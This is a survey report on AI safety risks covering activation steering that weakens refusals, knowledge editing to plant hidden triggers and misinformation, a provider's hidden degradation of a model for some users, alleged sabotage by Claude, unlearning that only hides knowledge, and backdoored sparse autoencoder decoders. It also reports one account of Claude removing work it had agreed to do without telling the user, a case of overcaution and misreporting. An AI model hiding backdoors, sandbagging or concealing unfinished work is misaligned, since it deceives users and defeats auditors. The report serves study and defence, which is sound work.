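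All three models in that study are old, but there is similar evidence for newer ones. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction for abstention, the tendency to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. A developer might well adjust this tendency to reduce made-up answers. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When steered along the abstention direction, Qwen 3.5 failed to refuse 72% of them, a Llama model 88% and Gemma 3 all of them. These rates count every coherent answer, including those with no harmful content. Removing the abstention direction's overlap with refusal lowered the rates for Qwen and Gemma to about 40% but hardly changed Llama's, so overlap with a single refusal direction can't be the whole explanation.

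Li and Kasneci (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. Steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model raised the average success rate of several attacks from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the rate only to 18.8%, while removing a direction trained for the purpose lowered it to 7.5% and kept most of steering's intended effect. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) also report in *OPIUM* that operators can often reduce the damage. Operators can therefore avoid this accident if they think to look for it.

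Some steering makes a model safer. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined a method that adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and stops adding it when training ends. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights on data full of hallucinated answers. When they added the hallucination direction during training, the success rate of attacks fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in a Llama model, and from 72.3% to 4.4% and from 91.2% to 6.3% in two Qwen models. Much of this drop probably only offset damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much less safe.

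For sycophancy, the results depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while safety stayed level or improved on two others. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely moved in any of the experiments, even when the attack success rate changed by more than 80 points. A developer who tested only a steered model's capabilities would therefore have missed these changes in safety.

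Evidence about the most capable closed models is scarce. According to *Section 4b*, a set of web notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive tool calls (such as deleting files) by about 4%. Steering it towards negative emotions or rigour reduced them by 5% to 6%. Few operators would expect a more cheerful model to be a safety risk, though the effects are small and concern caution rather than refusal.

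*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports much broader misbehaviour across unrelated tasks. But it is weak evidence of accidental harm, because the researchers took their steering vectors from models that had already been fine-tuned.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat the safety tests whenever they change it. This advice seems right and applies equally to people who adapt open models, most of whom have no safety team.

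### Planting facts by editing the weights

Steering can also be made permanent. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into weight changes to make models safer and more truthful. Knowledge editing is narrower and targets a single fact.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that four properties make model editing attractive to attackers. One is accessibility, because free software with worked examples lets people with little programming experience use it. Another is that most methods need only one example per fact, while ordinary fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands. In one comparison on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, two methods changed ten facts in about 7 and 170 seconds, although the faster one required some training beforehand.

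Editing is also accurate by three measures. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the planted answer to the original question, generalisation is how often it does so when someone rewords the question, and specificity is how often unrelated answers stay the same. One method scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalisation on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights. Roughly one reworded question in eight therefore failed to produce the planted answer.

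Finally, Youssef and colleagues call editing stealthy because it leaves unrelated knowledge and general abilities mostly intact. An edited model is also no larger and runs at the same speed. A user who notices a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. These properties help hide an edit from users and broad tests of ability, but are less effective against an inspector who can compare the weights with a trusted copy of the original.

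The paper reviews four kinds of misuse:

- Hidden triggers. Suppose that a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. An attacker who has planted a trigger in the model gets a yes whenever an application contains certain words, while every other applicant gets the usual decision. In one study, researchers planted triggers using as few as 15 examples in about two minutes, and the triggers survived later fine-tuning.
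- Bias. Chen and colleagues found that a single planted sentence could make a model more biased in general. A sentence about gender, for example, increased bias in most of the other categories they tested in Llama 3, which included race, religion and disability.
- Broken safety training. Hazra and colleagues planted an unethical answer on one topic, and the model then gave more unethical answers on other topics too. An edit to a fact can therefore have the same result as an attack on refusal.
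- Misinformation. Chen and colleagues had more success with false claims about everyday matters, such as the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, than with false claims about obscure cell biology. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, models that the team had edited and trained to be persuasive passed false facts on to unedited models in conversation.

These are all laboratory demonstrations, and Youssef and colleagues describe no case of an attacker using knowledge editing in the real world. Some of the studies also used in-context editing, which puts the false fact in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who controls the input could use this method to cause harm, but couldn't use it to hide a false fact in a downloaded model file.

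### Objections to the argument

One objection to treating editing as a threat is that it damages the model. Some single edits have caused models to produce nonsense, and a long series of edits makes a model forget first the earlier edits and eventually much else. Youssef and colleagues reply that researchers have already fixed some of these failures with small changes to the methods, and that other types of editing seem to avoid them. The damage also matters less to an attacker who wants only one loan approved or one rumour repeated than to one who hopes to change all of a model's answers about politics or medicine.

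A second objection is that most people use commercial chatbots, whose makers control the weights. The authors reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee with access to the weights could also edit a commercial model. People may also read an edited model's output without using the model, for instance in a news article. The authors rate these indirect users as the most vulnerable because they may not know that a model was involved. The reply is convincing about who could be harmed, but it gives no indication of how many people that might be.

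Sceptics also say that editing adds nothing new, since unedited models already contain biases and errors. The paper concedes that the types of harm are familiar, but argues that edits can be more targeted, and that many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a single edit doesn't produce. In the loan example, a bank that tested its model for unfair treatment of women or older applicants might find nothing wrong, because the planted behaviour concerns a few words that only the attacker knows.

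### How far a planted fact spreads

A planted fact does more damage if the model also draws conclusions from it. Suppose someone edits a model to place a company's headquarters in Turin instead of Lyon. If the model had fully absorbed the change, it would also name Turin's mayor when asked who governs the city where the company is based. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited models draw such conclusions.

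The benchmark combines four existing datasets, for a total of 6,863 cases. Most concern misinformation, including 3,000 false facts with questions that take two or more steps to answer and 1,868 real changes in the world over time. Another 127 concern bias, and 800 concern unsafe behaviour. The researchers edited each model and measured whether it gave the planted answer to a direct question, whether it answered the separate steps of a longer question correctly, and whether its final answer followed from the planted fact. Each case had several rewordings, and the model had to get only one right for the case to count as a success, so the scores may overstate how well the attack works.

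For the method behind the GPT2-XL figures, the results before and after editing were:

| Model | Planted fact given | Separate steps correct | Final answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% → 100% | 26.9% → 59.4% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% → 86.1% | 31.3% → 50.7% | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.8% → 98.9% | 25.9% → 52.1% | 16.7% → 18.3% |

The models nearly always repeated the false fact but rarely reasoned from it. In the example above, the edited model would place the company in Turin but might well name the mayor of Lyon when asked for the mayor of the company's home city. Such contradictions limit the damage and give a careful questioner something to look for. They offer little protection if the attacker only wants a false answer to a direct question, and the results on multi-step questions don't apply to hidden triggers.

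Results varied a good deal between methods. Another weight-editing method barely changed the answers, while a method that uses an added memory brought Llama 3 8B to 47.9% on final answers. False claims about everyday matters were again easier to implant than obscure ones. Real changes in the world also spread further than invented facts (45.6% against 21.0% for Llama 3 8B with the method in the table). Mao and colleagues infer that plausible edits take effect more readily, but a model could also have learned about some of the real changes in its original training.

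Mao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four standard tests after planting misinformation in it, to see whether the edits had caused visible damage. Its score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no questions, from 33.0% to 31.9% on factual questions and from 85.2% to 83.9% on a test of inference. Its score on school maths stayed at 99.6%, which is suspiciously high for a model of this size, so that test may not have been able to detect a loss. The team concludes that malicious edits are hard to notice.

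Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The method in the table preserved only 41% to 50% of the model's correct answers to a separate set of unrelated questions, depending on the model. Perhaps these questions were closer to the edited facts than the standard tests were. Someone who runs a few general benchmarks would still find the edit hard to notice, but an auditor who asks about neighbouring facts has a better chance of catching it. These results also weaken the claim by Youssef and colleagues that most methods disturb little besides the target.

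Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, supplying the false facts as text rather than altering the models' weights. The best method led GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to the false conclusion in about 70% of cases, compared with 63% for the weaker GPT-3.5. When 3,000 false facts were supplied at once, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46%. Stronger models may well be better at following a false premise to its conclusion. But people often want a model to rely on the text they give it, so these results are weak evidence of how a large model would behave if a false fact were planted in its weights.

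The study's weight edits were all made to GPT2-XL or to models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Hase and colleagues' high success rates, described earlier, came from a model with 6 billion. Neither study shows whether an edit would survive in a large reasoning model from 2026, which might detect, while reasoning through a question, that the planted fact contradicts other things it has learned.

### Nobody checks the re-uploaded file

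An edited model is only dangerous to other people if they use it, and the usual way of sharing models makes it fairly easy to get them to do so. People download open models from sites such as Hugging Face, change them and upload the results with a description of the improvement. Youssef and colleagues point out that no one, including the site, verifies that the new file came from the stated model, data and training. An uploader can also choose a name that is easily mistaken for the original's.

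They give the example of a model that someone advertises as better at summarising news. The uploader has fine-tuned it on news articles, and it does write better summaries, but the file also contains edits that favour one political side. Anyone who tests the advertised skill will be satisfied. Comparing the weights with the original model's won't show whether someone has planted such edits either, because honest fine-tuning changes many weights and the edits would be a small part of the difference. The inspector would need to know which changes the stated training should have produced.

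The same uncertainty affects models shared with their refusals removed, known in slang as "abliterated" models. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) compares these models with the originals on cybersecurity tasks. It notes that the studies behind the technique don't establish how each model released under that label was made. In earlier work it reviews, removing refusals was associated with large gains on security tasks in some model families and worse performance in others. Someone who downloads one of these models can expect it to refuse less, but can't tell from the label whether the uploader also damaged its abilities or planted other behaviour in it.

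## Hidden steering by a model's own provider

Customers of a closed model see only its answers. They can't examine the model file, as someone who downloads a suspicious model can, so they have to trust that the company is running the model it advertised. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would weaken its new model Claude Fable 5 on certain requests without telling the people who sent them. It dropped the policy within 48 hours. Almost all the public evidence about the case comes from Anthropic.

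### What makes an intervention hidden

Inference is the stage at which a finished model answers requests. A hidden inference-time intervention is a change that the provider makes to the running model's behaviour without telling the user. In the form Anthropic described, a classifier c first checks the request x, and the result decides which version of the model answers:

answer = M(x) if c(x) = 0, or M*(x) if c(x) = 1

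M is the model as released, and M* is an altered version of it. The provider might rewrite the prompt before M* receives it, add a steering vector to the activations, or change a few weights. In every case, the user gets an answer labelled as coming from M.

| | When the provider acts | Who is affected | What the user learns at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | When the request arrives | Senders of flagged requests | The provider has declined the request |
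| Disclosed fallback | When the request arrives | Senders of flagged requests | A different model has answered |
| Hidden intervention | When the request arrives | Often only senders of flagged requests | Nothing |
| Ordinary training | Before release | Everyone who uses the model | Nothing, but all users get the same weights |

The last distinction is less firm than the table suggests, because training can also produce behaviour that appears only on certain requests, for example through planted triggers. But when everyone has the same weights, users can compare results and outsiders can test the model that users will get. Neither check works well if the provider alters the model for a few people at a time.

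A provider can also disclose a policy but hide each use of it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anyone who read far enough into the documentation could learn that the limits existed, but nobody could tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

### The announcement of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. Its launch post listed three areas that classifiers would watch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests in these areas instead, and Anthropic would tell the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post written the next day, points out that a fourth area appeared only in the system card.

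This was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest training stage), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original passage. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. Anthropic would instead limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights.

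Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, these figures would mean that more than 30% of requests from the affected organisations would get weakened answers. The real share could be much lower, since companies that build AI probably send more traffic than most.

The card did not specify which method applied to which request, or how much worse the answers would be. The words "such as" also meant that Anthropic may have used methods it didn't name. So it is not publicly known whether a steering vector ever changed a customer's answer, although Anthropic later confirmed that hidden limits of some kind were in force. Some press accounts confused the methods. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described a silent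 switch to a less capable model, which the original passage had expressly ruled out.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company feared speeding up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop the people most willing to break it. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that, for national-security reasons, Anthropic also did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

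### Objections and the reversal

Researchers objected within hours. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would both advance the frontier and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the measure strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on medical research that uses AI. Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

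Other complaints were about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them annoying, and asked why it couldn't use one for AI research too.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. On 10 June it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The next day it revised the card to match. According to Anthropic (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps now automatically switch flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show the user its name. Programs that call Fable directly through Anthropic's main interface get a refusal with a stated reason, unless the developer has opted in to the automatic switch.

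This answered Lambert's main objection, though he added that it did not fully restore trust. Howard's objection stands because developers who trigger the classifier still get a weaker model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### Was secrecy worth it?

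In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the limits so that it could release Fable 5 quickly with few false alarms. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, while a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. An evader learns from a notice that an attempt has failed, and an automated search can use thousands of such notices to improve, whereas a slightly worse answer is a much weaker signal.

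Some evidence also suggests that hidden limits can be narrower than visible ones. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no visible fallback, so the three visible filters may have interrupted up to 5% of sessions. The hidden limit was supposed to affect 0.03% of traffic. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures use different units and cover different subjects. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, and one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics of a published machine-learning paper. He added that the work was still good and that he would not have known about the change without the notice.

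His experience supports the secrecy argument, since a weakened answer can pass unnoticed. But it also shows a flaw in the policy, because users who can't tell that a classifier has flagged them can't report a mistake. The claim of "very few false positives" therefore rested on Anthropic's own measurements. The same post argues that the company would lose the information and incentive it needed to improve the classifier, and that the scope of the limits could grow without anyone outside noticing. Its author had spoken to friends in safety research, and almost none of them could work out whether their projects would trigger the limits, so they became reluctant to use Fable at all.

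The secrecy would have worked less well against a large rival laboratory than against an independent researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable normally completes 80% of a certain kind of engineering task and that a hidden limit lowers this to 70%. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 290 affected tasks and 290 comparable unaffected ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large laboratory could run that many tasks, and much of its work has measurable results, such as the speed of a training run. An independent researcher with a dozen requests would have almost no chance of detecting the difference.

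The best reply for defenders of secrecy is that a tester does need a fair comparison. Someone who has never seen Fable's full ability at chip design may not know what to compare the weakened answers with. But the limits would probably have been hardest to detect for small users, who were the least likely to be building a frontier model, and Anthropic had already told its rivals that the limits existed.

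It is also odd that Anthropic hid its safeguards for AI research but used visible ones for cybersecurity and biological weapons, the areas that would seem to need secrecy most if it protects so well against evasion. The forum post points this out but does not explain it. Anthropic's statement suggests the reason was that the company was in a hurry and did not yet have a good enough visible filter for AI research.

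### Effects on the model

The revised card still describes a check on model welfare that most of the news coverage left out. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether its models have welfare, meaning interests that could matter morally, and it checked the hidden safeguards for two possible harms.

The first was distress. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and Anthropic reports that running copies of Mythos 5, which shares Fable's weights, showed apparent distress as a result. Its staff then tracked distress using outward signs and internal probes. The version they launched caused no increase in distress compared with the model without the safeguard. The prototypes also show that these interventions could break the model's reasoning as well as make it less useful, which fits the side effects researchers have found when steering open models.

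The second possible harm was that the safeguards would go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. In separate interviews, the model asked for welfare checks on changes to its internals while it runs. It accepted steering for safety and research but was uneasy about broader uses. It prefers the visible fallback but still has some concerns about it.

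It is unclear how much weight these answers deserve. In a set of automated interviews, 99% of Mythos 5's responses included a statement that the model could not tell accurate self-perception from pattern-completion that imitates it. The interviews are better evidence of what Anthropic considered before launch than of what the model experiences.

### The accusations of November

Suspicion of hidden steering continued after the policy ended. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) reports that the claim received nearly 3 million views. Three days later a developer known as Astropulse posted a comparison of two image models. One, built with Claude's help, had trained for 24,000 steps,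 and the other, built by Google's Gemini Neon, for only 4,000. He said that Gemini had then audited his other projects, and that removing Claude's changes made one of them run 1.6 times faster.

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano on 25 November that the company does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time". In a longer post two days later, he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He suggested that some of the reports looked like overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He also called the two days of hidden limits in June a mistake. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) noted on 28 November that Anthropic had issued no formal company notice, so his posts, which use "we", are the closest thing to an official denial.

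The public evidence for deliberate sabotage is poor. Astropulse's comparison has no control. Two assistants made different choices on one project, and one of them could simply have written bad code. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that when Xinya Du corrected one of the experiments behind the accusations, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7%. Some accusers also pressed Claude until it confessed. The software founder Drew Breunig answered that interrogating a model proves nothing, and he is right, because models often agree with a user who insists.

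Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, made a complaint that is harder to dismiss. He said that Claude had agreed to add a racial filter to his product, then removed it without telling him. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) treats this as a possible example of overcaution, if Kozloski's description is accurate. Many people will sympathise with Claude, but if his account is true, it concealed from a customer that it had not done the work, even though no one at Anthropic had intervened.

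Arbus also disclosed that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills in Fable 5.2 during training, including work on kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips). This left the model about as capable in those areas as Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who asks for help with a kernel still gets a weaker answer than Anthropic could have provided, and is not told so at the time. Unlike in June, every user has the same limited model, so anyone can measure the limit, and no classifier picks out particular customers.

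Outsiders can't check the rest of the denial because they can't see the servers. The company had used the same kind of intervention five months earlier. Screenshots of the outdated card circulated as supporting evidence in November.

### Published standards and the deployed system

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* draws a broader lesson from the June case. AI companies publish standards for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train their models towards them. But people use a larger system that also includes classifiers, hidden instructions and possibly steering. A company could train an honest model as promised and still make its answers less honest whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question. Inference integrity, in this sense, means that the whole system follows the standards its provider has published.

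Forethought sees a conflict of this kind in the Fable case. Claude's constitution requires the model to help as well as it can or make clear "any ways in which it is failing to do so". It specifically rejects deceptive sandbagging, or secretly performing below one's ability. The June safeguard made the deployed system do roughly that. Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs Claude's choices and not the company's, and that the model had not chosen to deceive anyone. That defence would do little for users, who get the same misleading answer either way.

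The original card contained a similar tension. Anthropic listed, among the risks of a misaligned model, that it might undermine research at other large AI developers, but also announced that it would quietly make the model less useful for some of that research. Withholding help is milder than planting errors, which Anthropic never said it would do. But a customer who received poor code would have trouble telling whether the cause was a scheming model or a safeguard working as intended.

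Forethought worries most about changes that a provider never discloses. The provider could introduce and remove them quickly, and could target one political group or even one person. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain posts might ask AI companies for something similar. Undisclosed changes would be very hard to detect in overall statistics. If a change affects a share q of requests and lowers the success rate on them by d, the average success rate falls by q × d. If q is Anthropic's figure of 0.03% and d is an invented 10 percentage points, the average falls by 0.003 percentage points.

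Forethought gives no example of a provider slanting answers in this way, and the Fable case shows only that a provider was willing to make answers less useful. A consistent, fluent political slant is harder to produce through steering because steering often damages the text. But the provider can also use prompts and fine-tuning, which don't have this weakness.

Published standards are still useful when people can find out what the company has done, because they give people something definite to hold it to. Critics could identify a conflict in June because both the constitution and the card were public.

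### What could reassure users

Forethought's first proposal is that a company pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions. The company would have to disclose any such interventions prominently, not in a paragraph deep in a 319-page card. The pledge would place little burden on an honest company, and breaking it would be a clear breach of promise where there is now only a vague grievance. Arbus's statement about answers "at serving time" is a start, but it covers one subject and describes current practice without promising anything about the future. A pledge would also need careful wording, because if it covered only changes made at inference, a company could train the same conditional behaviour into the weights without breaking it.

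The second proposal is a system spec, which would apply the published standard to the whole deployed system, including its filters and any steering. The revised section of the Fable card already resembles a small part of one, because Anthropic states which subjects trigger the classifiers and what happens on each of its interfaces. A company could publish this information without revealing a filter's exact cutoff. This seems the most useful of the voluntary measures, since a company could no longer use the excuse that a rule applies to the model but not to the company operating it.

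Both measures depend on someone inside the company speaking up when it breaks the rules. Forethought argues that a hidden intervention should be as reasonable a ground for whistleblowing as a violation of the model's published standards. Engineers have to build and maintain the intervention, so somebody will know about it. However, a steering vector aimed at a few accounts might need only a handful of people, and a public pledge doesn't protect any of them from dismissal or a lawsuit. Protecting them would require contract terms or legislation.

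Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges give rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them. Verification is also the hardest of the four to do well. An inspector can't detect steering from the weights, but could run a random sample of real requests on a trusted copy of the model and look for answers that the copy would be very unlikely to give. If 0.03% of requests were affected, the sample would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, and the inspector would still have to recognise it among the normal variation in a model's answers. Sampling won't work for a change aimed at a single person, so the inspector would have to examine the software that handles requests before and while the model runs, and confirm that the company's servers are running that software.

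## How an audit of internals can give a false clean result

Even an auditor with full access to a model can be wrongly reassured. Someone may have hidden a problem in the model or altered the tool that reads its activations. The developer may have run several honest analyses and published only the most favorable one. A probe can also, through no one's fault, measure something other than what its name suggests. Auditors need a different check for each of these failures.

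### Knowledge that is hidden but still there

Unlearning is further training intended to make a model forget chosen material, such as methods for attacking computer systems, while keeping everything else. Developers usually check whether it worked by testing the model on the material it was meant to forget. If the model scores no better than guessing, it looks safe.

Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, to test publicly released models that had gone through this kind of training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. On this measure, 14 of the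 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

The two tests can disagree because choosing a letter takes an extra step. After recognising the right answer, the model has to connect it to the right letter, and unlearning can break that connection without affecting recognition. In the second test, the wording of an answer can sometimes give it away, so an auditor would want to compare the results with those of a model that never learned the material.

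The evidence from inside the models is stronger. In several of the models, which each had about 460,000 neurons, the researchers restored only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. In their companion study, it took between 44 and 273 neurons to knock out a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The few dozen restored neurons could therefore hardly have held all the missing knowledge, and more likely had been blocking it.

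The blocking took two main forms. With some methods, text about cybersecurity acted as a hidden trigger that disrupted the model's computation. These methods produced the most convincing exam scores, so a developer who chose a method by its score would probably have picked one of them. With others, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the model and then be outranked near the output. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. This is an effect of the training, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the models were deliberately underperforming.

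*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how this can happen in a very small network. Suppose a network computes a score s for some feature and outputs max(0, s + b), where b is a constant. If s is 4 when the feature is present and 1 when it is absent, the outputs are 4 and 1 when b = 0. Training that lowers b to −5 turns both outputs into 0. The feature seems to be gone, but s still separates the two cases, and restoring b makes the outputs differ again. The study doesn't establish that language models forget in the same way.

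Hiding knowledge in a model still makes it harder to reach, which may be enough against casual users but is less effective against persistent ones. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study in which models that had passed the standard tests revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten when researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on ordinary questions can create "a false sense of security".

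A block is even weaker against someone who has the weights. In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts that can't be inferred from the first set. The forum post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers a plausible explanation. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so a small amount of retraining only has to reconnect questions to knowledge the model still has.

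An auditor can therefore go beyond an exam score by ranking the full answers, briefly retraining the model on a sample of the forgotten material, and looking for the knowledge in the activations. Results from the activations need careful interpretation, because a model may need to tell two situations apart in order to behave well in both. An auditor who treated every readable concept as a danger would fail every model that can recognise a harmful request. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained a deceptive behaviour out of two reasoning models. Afterwards, probes could still distinguish the two kinds of context used in the training with accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. A probe trained to predict which individual questions the original models would give way on did little better than chance, so the researchers declined to say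 whether any inclination to deceive had survived.

The same problem arises when someone has added a behaviour instead of suppressing knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also ran a blind audit of 68 small add-ons to models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. It correctly identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the largest change made by fine-tuning, and 75% when it also had neuron readings.

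One add-on made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings found it all three times. The best-equipped auditor still failed in a quarter of its attempts. Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using descriptions of what each model had been trained to do. An auditor of a commercial model has no such descriptions to check its answers against.

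An auditor who has the original model can run a check that takes less work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data. The check is less likely to help when a planted behaviour is a small part of broad, otherwise legitimate training.

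### Tools that someone has altered

All these checks assume that the tool itself is sound. Some systems feed an SAE decoder's reconstruction of an activation back into the model, usually so that an operator can steer the model by turning features up or down. The model then continues from whatever the decoder produces.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only the decoder. Suppose that the encoder reports two active features, with strengths 2 and 1, and that the decoder stores the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for them. The rebuilt activation is

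2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0)

If someone changes the first direction to (1, 0, 0.5), the result is (2, 1, 1). The encoder still outputs strengths of 2 and 1, so an auditor looking at the features would see no change. But the third entry of the result has changed, and the rest of the model computes from it.

The team tried this on published SAEs for three open models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. Their harmless aim was to make the models add an unrequested line of code that prints a greeting. They tested each model with the SAE at many points. The median rate at which the models added the line was 92.4% for Gemma, 87.8% for Qwen and 88.1% for Llama. Without an SAE, or with the original one, the models never added it.

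A version that responded only to a cue in the prompt was much less reliable. It behaved as intended on 98.6% of tasks at best, in the Gemma model, but the median across all positions was 9% to 14% in the three models. Each result comes from a single training run.

Standard quality tests gave little warning. In the nine altered SAEs that the team examined most closely, the error in the rebuilt activations rose by at most 4.17%, and results on tests of how selectively an operator could use the features hardly changed. In one of the Qwen SAEs, a common measure of how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions did fall sharply, from 76.8% to 60.5%. But an auditor would need a trusted copy of the same SAE to notice the drop, because some unaltered SAEs are poor too. Inserting the original Llama SAE, for example, cut the model's median success rate on programming tasks from 67.6% to 20.1%, so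 an auditor could easily blame strange behaviour on a poor SAE.

Identifying a feature therefore doesn't establish what it will do. The encoder determines which features appear in the auditor's list, while the decoder and later layers determine how those features affect the answer. The two lookalike features for green showed the same gap between identification and effect without any tampering.

This attack matters less to an auditor who only reads the features and never puts the rebuilt activation back into the model, because the altered decoder then has no effect on the model and the feature readings are as good as before. It matters much more when the SAE stays in place while customers use the model. Altering the encoder or the feature labels would threaten a read-only audit more directly, but Ahlers and colleagues changed neither.

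To check for a tampered decoder, an auditor can run the same prompts with no SAE, with the supplied SAE and with a trusted one, then compare the answers. The auditor could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the date, in case one of them is a trigger. Ahlers and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison along with integrity checks on the SAE file, but they tested neither.

### Explanations chosen to flatter

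A developer can mislead an auditor without altering anything if there are several defensible explanations to choose from. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed this for systems simpler than language models. It considered a company that must explain the decisions of an unfair automated system. A common way to do this is to publish a short list of rules that agrees with the system in most cases. Many such lists exist, so the company can search for one that agrees closely with the system but looks much fairer than the system does.

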